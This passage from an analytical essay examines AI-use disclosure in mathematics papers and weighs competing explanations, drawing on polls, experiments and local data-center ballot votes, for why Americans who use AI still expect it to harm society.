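Mathematicians who use AI seem much more likely to disclose it than the scientists He and Bu studied. The table gives percentages of all papers, including those whose authors used no AI. In De Bie's sample, 40% of all papers disclosed AI use, so at least 40% of those that used AI disclosed it. If only 60% had used it, two thirds of those would have disclosed it. The sample is small, so the minimum could be nearer 32%, but that is still far above one in 40.

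The kind of help may explain part of this. A mathematician who reports that a model proved a lemma is describing her method, and if she left it out, she would be claiming the proof as her own. Someone who admits that a model wrote her introduction gains nothing and invites the suspicion that she can't write. De Bie thinks that even in mathematics, authors often have no obligation to mention language editing, although he recommends doing so.

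Disclosure can also help readers check a paper. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed statements of AI use. His essay belongs to a series prompted by AI making papers easy to produce while refereeing them remains laborious. De Bie recommends stating which model an author used, for which theorem, and whether it explored ideas, proved results or reviewed them. These details help a referee decide what to check most closely, such as a lemma that a model proved, whereas a general statement like "We used AI" gives almost no guidance.

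Authors can disclose their use of AI and still take responsibility for their work, which answers Cantrill's worry that disclosure dilutes responsibility. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, recommends that mathematicians disclose all use of AI tools, remain personally responsible for the correctness of their results and refuse to list AI systems as authors, according to The Next Web.

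Some authors are still reluctant to disclose their AI use. De Bie wrote to the authors by hand about all 152 papers, partly in the hope of some human contact, and asked those without an AI statement to add one. He had received 33 replies when he published his results. Several authors promised to add a statement, others refused to name the model they had used, and some of the replies were themselves AI-generated. Springer has told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Once authors must declare their AI use, the number of declarations will be a weaker measure of how willing they are to admit it.

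## Competing explanations of the gap

An office worker might use a chatbot every morning and still tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good. She may excuse her own use of AI but resent other people's. She may benefit from using it herself while the harms are spread across everyone. She may think, as many people do, that her own life is going better than the country is. Or she may like the chatbot she chose and resent the AI that companies and governments impose on her. People like her may also be rare, with AI's enthusiasts and opponents being mostly different people. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

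### Leniency towards oneself

If leniency towards oneself explained the hostility in polls, people would be objecting mainly to how others use AI. The 2024 ChatGPT studies make this plausible, since participants thought they themselves used ChatGPT for inspiration while others outsourced their work to it. Someone who believes this can enjoy using AI and still expect it to ruin schools, because she thinks most students will use it badly.

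However, participants in those studies rated their own use as only about 12% more acceptable than other people's, and the earlier surveys on messaging tools found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Leniency toward oneself that is this weak and inconsistent is unlikely to be the main reason why more than twice as many Americans expect AI to harm society as expect it to help.

People who never use AI are also hostile to it, even though they have no use of their own to excuse. In the NORC survey, 65% of them expected AI to make society worse, and they made up nearly half of all respondents who expected this.

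Some of Americans' worries about AI also have little to do with how other people use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and a company can lose its customers' data even when those customers use its product carefully.

### Private gains and shared costs

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and AI saves each user time worth $50 a month. Each person's use also costs the town $80 a month through higher power bills, lost jobs and unreliable information. The adults share that cost equally, at eight cents each. The table shows one adult's monthly gain or loss, to the nearest dollar.

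| What the other residents do | She uses AI | She does not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | +$50 | $0 |
| Half of them use it | +$10 | −$40 |
| Everybody uses it | −$30 | −$80 |

Each resident is $50 better off using AI, whatever the others do, so they all use it. Each then loses $30, though they would have broken even if nobody had used it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A resident who understands it will keep using AI and vote to restrict it for everyone. This isn't hypocritical, because giving it up alone would cost her $50 and save each neighbour eight cents.

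The example depends on high costs. If each person's use cost the town $30 instead of $80, people would each gain $20 when everybody used AI, and a ban would make them all worse off. The real costs are very uncertain.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse one possible shared harm. In the model, each user benefits, but AI-generated material makes later AI systems worse. People who get used to AI for unimportant tasks also start using it for important ones, where they lose more. The paper concludes that without intervention this will "assuredly" reduce collective welfare. That is too confident for a result from a mathematical model, since AI systems have so far kept improving as AI-generated text has spread.

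There is better evidence that people sometimes use products they wish did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments about social media with college students, using real money. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) summarises the results for TikTok. Users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average if other people kept using it, but they would have paid $24 to have all accounts on campus shut down, including their own.

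Some of the same economists then studied AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much money they would give up for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Winners of a prize draw received the subscription if their figure was higher than a randomly chosen cash bonus, and the cash otherwise, so parents did best by answering honestly.

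Parents put a value on the subscription in four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. On average, it was worth $1.83 more to them for every ten-point increase. Going from 20% to 80% therefore raised its value by about $11, or more than 60%.

About half the parents, chosen at random, also read about an experiment that gave high-school students unrestricted access to AI for a semester. When those students later had to work without it, they scored almost 20% lower in quantitative reasoning than students who had not been given access. Parents who read this became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but they valued the subscription about as highly as the other parents did. Among those who read it, 57% preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

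About 93% of parents in the two main experiments said their teenager had some experience with AI tools. So even among parents who did not read the warning, at least 37% must have both preferred a ban and had a child with such experience. This is good evidence that the same people can want AI for their own family and less of it for everyone.

Schools may be a special case because university places depend partly on how students rank against each other, whereas an office worker who answers her emails faster does not slow down her colleagues. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents who favoured a ban why they still let their child use AI, only about a fifth mentioned the risk of falling behind, though this was the most common kind of answer. The results also cover only the half of recruits who correctly answered a question about how the bidding worked.

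Shared costs alone can't explain why people who use AI every day are less pessimistic about its effect on society than people who never use it. In the example of the town, everyone bears the same shared costs, so the two groups should agree. In the NORC survey, only 31% of daily users expected AI to make society worse, less than half the share among people who never use it. People who benefit from AI may overlook its costs, or people who think it harmless may be more willing to use it.

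### One's own life and the state of the country

In many polls, people rate their own circumstances well above the country's. Parents, for example, know their own child's school from experience but learn about the nation's schools largely from the news, which covers failures more than ordinary days. If the gap in views of AI is just another example of this pattern, it should be about as large as the gaps on other subjects. Gallup's polls on schools and Congress and the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances allow a rough comparison.

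| Subject | Own circumstances | The country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools (Gallup, 2023) | 76% of parents satisfied with their oldest child's education | 36% of adults satisfied with the nation's schools | 40 points |
| Congress (Gallup, 2013) | 46% approve of their own representative | 16% approve of Congress | 30 points |
| Economy (Federal Reserve, 2024) | 73% doing at least okay financially | 29% rate the national economy as good or excellent | 44 points |
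| AI (Pew, 2026) | 23% expect a positive effect on themselves | 16% expect a positive effect on society | 7 points |

The difference for AI is by far the smallest, partly because Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". Among those who chose a side, 43% expected a positive effect on themselves and 29% expected one on society. That 14-point difference is still less than half the one for Congress.

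People are also content with their own circumstances in most of these polls, but more Americans expect AI to harm them personally than to benefit them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that more Americans see harm than good in AI's impact on their daily lives. People's habit of rating their own lives above the nation's can't explain why they are pessimistic about AI's effects on both.

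Users' reports about AI today look more like the polls on schools. Among chatbot users, 61% say chatbots help their productivity, while 16% of adults expect AI to have a positive effect on society. This gap overstates the support for the explanation, though, because it compares one present benefit with AI's whole effect over 20 years.

The explanation works best for jobs. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on the job market than people in most of the 32 countries surveyed. Yet American workers are less likely than people elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally. Both expectations could be correct if a minority of workers lose their jobs.

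### Enthusiasts and opponents as different people

If enthusiasts and opponents were different people, a country could have many of both without anyone holding conflicting views. Opinion would then depend heavily on how much people use AI, and few users would be hostile.

The first prediction is correct. 5W, a public relations firm, reports that daily users with a favourable view of AI outnumber those with an unfavourable one by 57 percentage points, while among people who rarely or never use it, unfavourable views lead by 42 points. NORC's survey, which used a probability sample, supports most of this. Among its daily users, those who expected a better society outnumbered those who expected a worse one by 35 points, while among occasional users and non-users combined, those who expected a worse one led by 41 points. The difference between the groups was therefore 76 points, compared with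 99 in 5W's results, though NORC asked a somewhat different question.

Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* reports that 29% of men and 17% of women expect AI to affect them personally for the better, while 27% of men and 33% of women expect the opposite. If there are equal numbers of men and women, men make up about 63% of those who expect to benefit.

Worry about AI's effects on society may keep some people from using it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) found that women who are concerned about these effects are less likely to use generative AI often, especially if they are young or have good digital skills. This suggests that users and opponents tend to be different people. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the shared-cost explanation, according to which a woman who abstains loses the benefit of AI and does almost nothing for society.

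The second prediction is wrong, because many users are hostile or at least worried. By the calculation from NORC's figures, about three in ten American adults use AI in their personal lives and expect it to make society worse. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey in which 77% of Americans used AI and 70% were concerned about its increasing use, so at least 47% were concerned users. Since 54% were comfortable using AI, at least 24% were both comfortable with it and concerned about its spread.

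Young adults don't fit the explanation either, since they use chatbots more than older people do but are more likely to expect AI to harm society. The explanation best fits daily users, most of whom expect AI to make society better.

### Chosen and imposed AI

A person can close a chatbot she chose to open, but she has less control when her employer requires her to use AI or a search engine puts an AI summary above the results she wanted. If this difference in control explains the gap, people should dislike the same AI more when they can't refuse it, and those who distrust companies and the government should be more hostile to AI.

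Distrust is common. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten are not confident that companies will develop and use it responsibly. According to Semafor, 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and Gallup says this share has fallen. In the contested congressional districts that Navigator Research surveyed in July 2026, 65% had an unfavourable view of AI companies and 23% a favourable one. In February, 54% of Americans told YouGov that companies were investing too much in AI.

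Ipsos attributes Americans' negative views partly to a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". This is plausible, but people who dislike AI for other reasons may come to distrust the companies that sell it, and the polls don't show which attitude came first.

Distrust of the government probably has only a modest effect on whether people expect AI to harm the country, judging by a rough comparison of the parties. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. If this distrust strongly affected opinion of AI, the parties should now disagree about AI's effects too. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States, a difference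 small enough to be sampling error. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of distrust of companies.

It is also unclear how many people have AI imposed on them. In a survey by Omni Calculator, a company that runs a calculator website, 22% of workers had official AI tools that their employer expected them to use, while 42% had approved tools that were optional. If these figures are roughly right, most workers are not required to use AI. AI summaries in search results reach more people. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of Americans read them. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot.

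Employers who require workers to use AI can also make them look more enthusiastic than they are. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a firm that gave its employees an AI assistant on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had tried it. The firm then required 200 queries from each employee, and the number who had tried it rose sharply. The study measured use rather than resentment, but it shows why growing use of AI at work is weak evidence that workers like it.

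Experiments have begun to compare reactions to wanted and unwanted AI. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) asked participants to imagine receiving help from ChatGPT or a colleague, either after asking for it or without asking. It measured how threatened they felt and whether they would accept such help in future, and concluded that unrequested AI help can feel threatening. But an unwanted offer of help is much milder than an order to use AI, and a colleague's unrequested help may be unwelcome too.

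In *Would I regret being different* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), British participants imagined being new at a consulting firm where their superior or their colleagues usually consulted either AI or a senior analyst. They then imagined consulting one or the other themselves and disappointing a client. They regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, though less so where AI was the norm. Whether the superior or the colleagues had set the norm made no significant difference. This counts slightly against the idea that people particularly mind pressure from above, but seeing a manager use AI is much milder pressure than being told to use it.

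Neither experiment measured opinion of AI's effect on society. An employer could test the explanation by making the same tool compulsory for a random half of its staff and optional for the rest, then asking both groups what they think of AI at work and in society.

### The data-center votes

On 3 November 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other measures, and defeated 13 that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. Voters opposed a limit only in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement for certain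 developments.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water and electricity demand, land use, noise, and pressure on local utilities. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in northern Florida says that people on their doorsteps brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". None of these objections concerns how other people write. Voters can worry about their electricity bills even if they have never received an AI-generated email, and so can voters who use ChatGPT every day.

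The votes partly fit the shared-cost explanation. A town that bans data centers avoids the noise and the strain on its power supply, while its residents can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. In the payoff table example, however, a ban would have ended both the harms and the benefits. The votes therefore show that people don't want to live with the local harms of AI, but not whether they would give up using it.

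Some of the measures were about control. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily, whether or not it involves AI. Perry, also in Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to provide financial guarantees to qualify for certain tax incentives. These votes fit the idea that people resent what others impose on them, though residents might make the same demands of a factory.

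The places that voted were not typical of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people tend to organise where opposition is already strong. National polls show widespread opposition, but less agreement than the votes did. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust the results* describes a poll in which 65% would not want an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs and water use. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Politico survey in which the share who would oppose one within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July. Pew's measure of general concern about AI rose by only two points in the year to June, so opposition to data centers seems to have causes of its own.

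### From a colleague's email to opinion of AI

In the experiments on people known to use AI, participants often thought less of someone for an AI-generated email or apology. That reaction does not necessarily explain why people tell pollsters that AI harms society, since a person can admire a colleague's efficient use of AI and still fear job losses.

Zhu and Molnar found that recipients rarely suspect an email is AI-generated unless someone mentions AI, so irritation at such messages can explain little of what people think of AI. Other AI material, such as fake pictures on social media, may irritate people more often, but the experiments on colleagues did not cover it.

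The influence may also run the other way. Wilkins cites Derek Leben, a professor of ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that people who dislike AI increasingly scrutinise the attitudes of their friends, relatives and coworkers. Someone who already believes AI destroys jobs may think badly of a colleague for using it. Or a separate belief could produce both reactions. A person who thinks rewards should follow effort might think less of a colleague who uses AI and also dislike an economy in which machines do more of the work.

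A few experiments measured something close to both attitudes in the same people. In one, a money-burning game run by Niszczota and Grützner, people who were more interested in technology were no gentler towards AI users. The researchers suggest that participants were punishing users for their character more than objecting to AI itself. If so, a person's opinion of AI may be a poor predictor of how they treat people who use it.

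Other results suggest a weak connection between people's views of AI and how they judge those who use it. In the Airbnb experiments of 2019, people with a better general opinion of AI trusted hosts only slightly more, and Schilke and Reimann found a smaller disclosure penalty among people who liked technology. But liking technology is different from expecting AI to be good for society. In the studies of worried women and of parents, researchers asked about AI's wider effects or about a ban for everyone, but they compared the answers with participants' own use or demand and did not ask what participants thought of other users.

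None of these studies measured both how harshly people judge an AI user and whether they think AI harms society. Researchers could ask the same people both questions, but a correlation would not show which attitude caused the other. They could also have participants exchange messages with a partner for several weeks, tell a random half that AI had written the partner's messages, and then ask everyone about AI's effect on the country. If those told about the AI were no more pessimistic than the rest, the experiments on colleagues would do little to explain the poll results.
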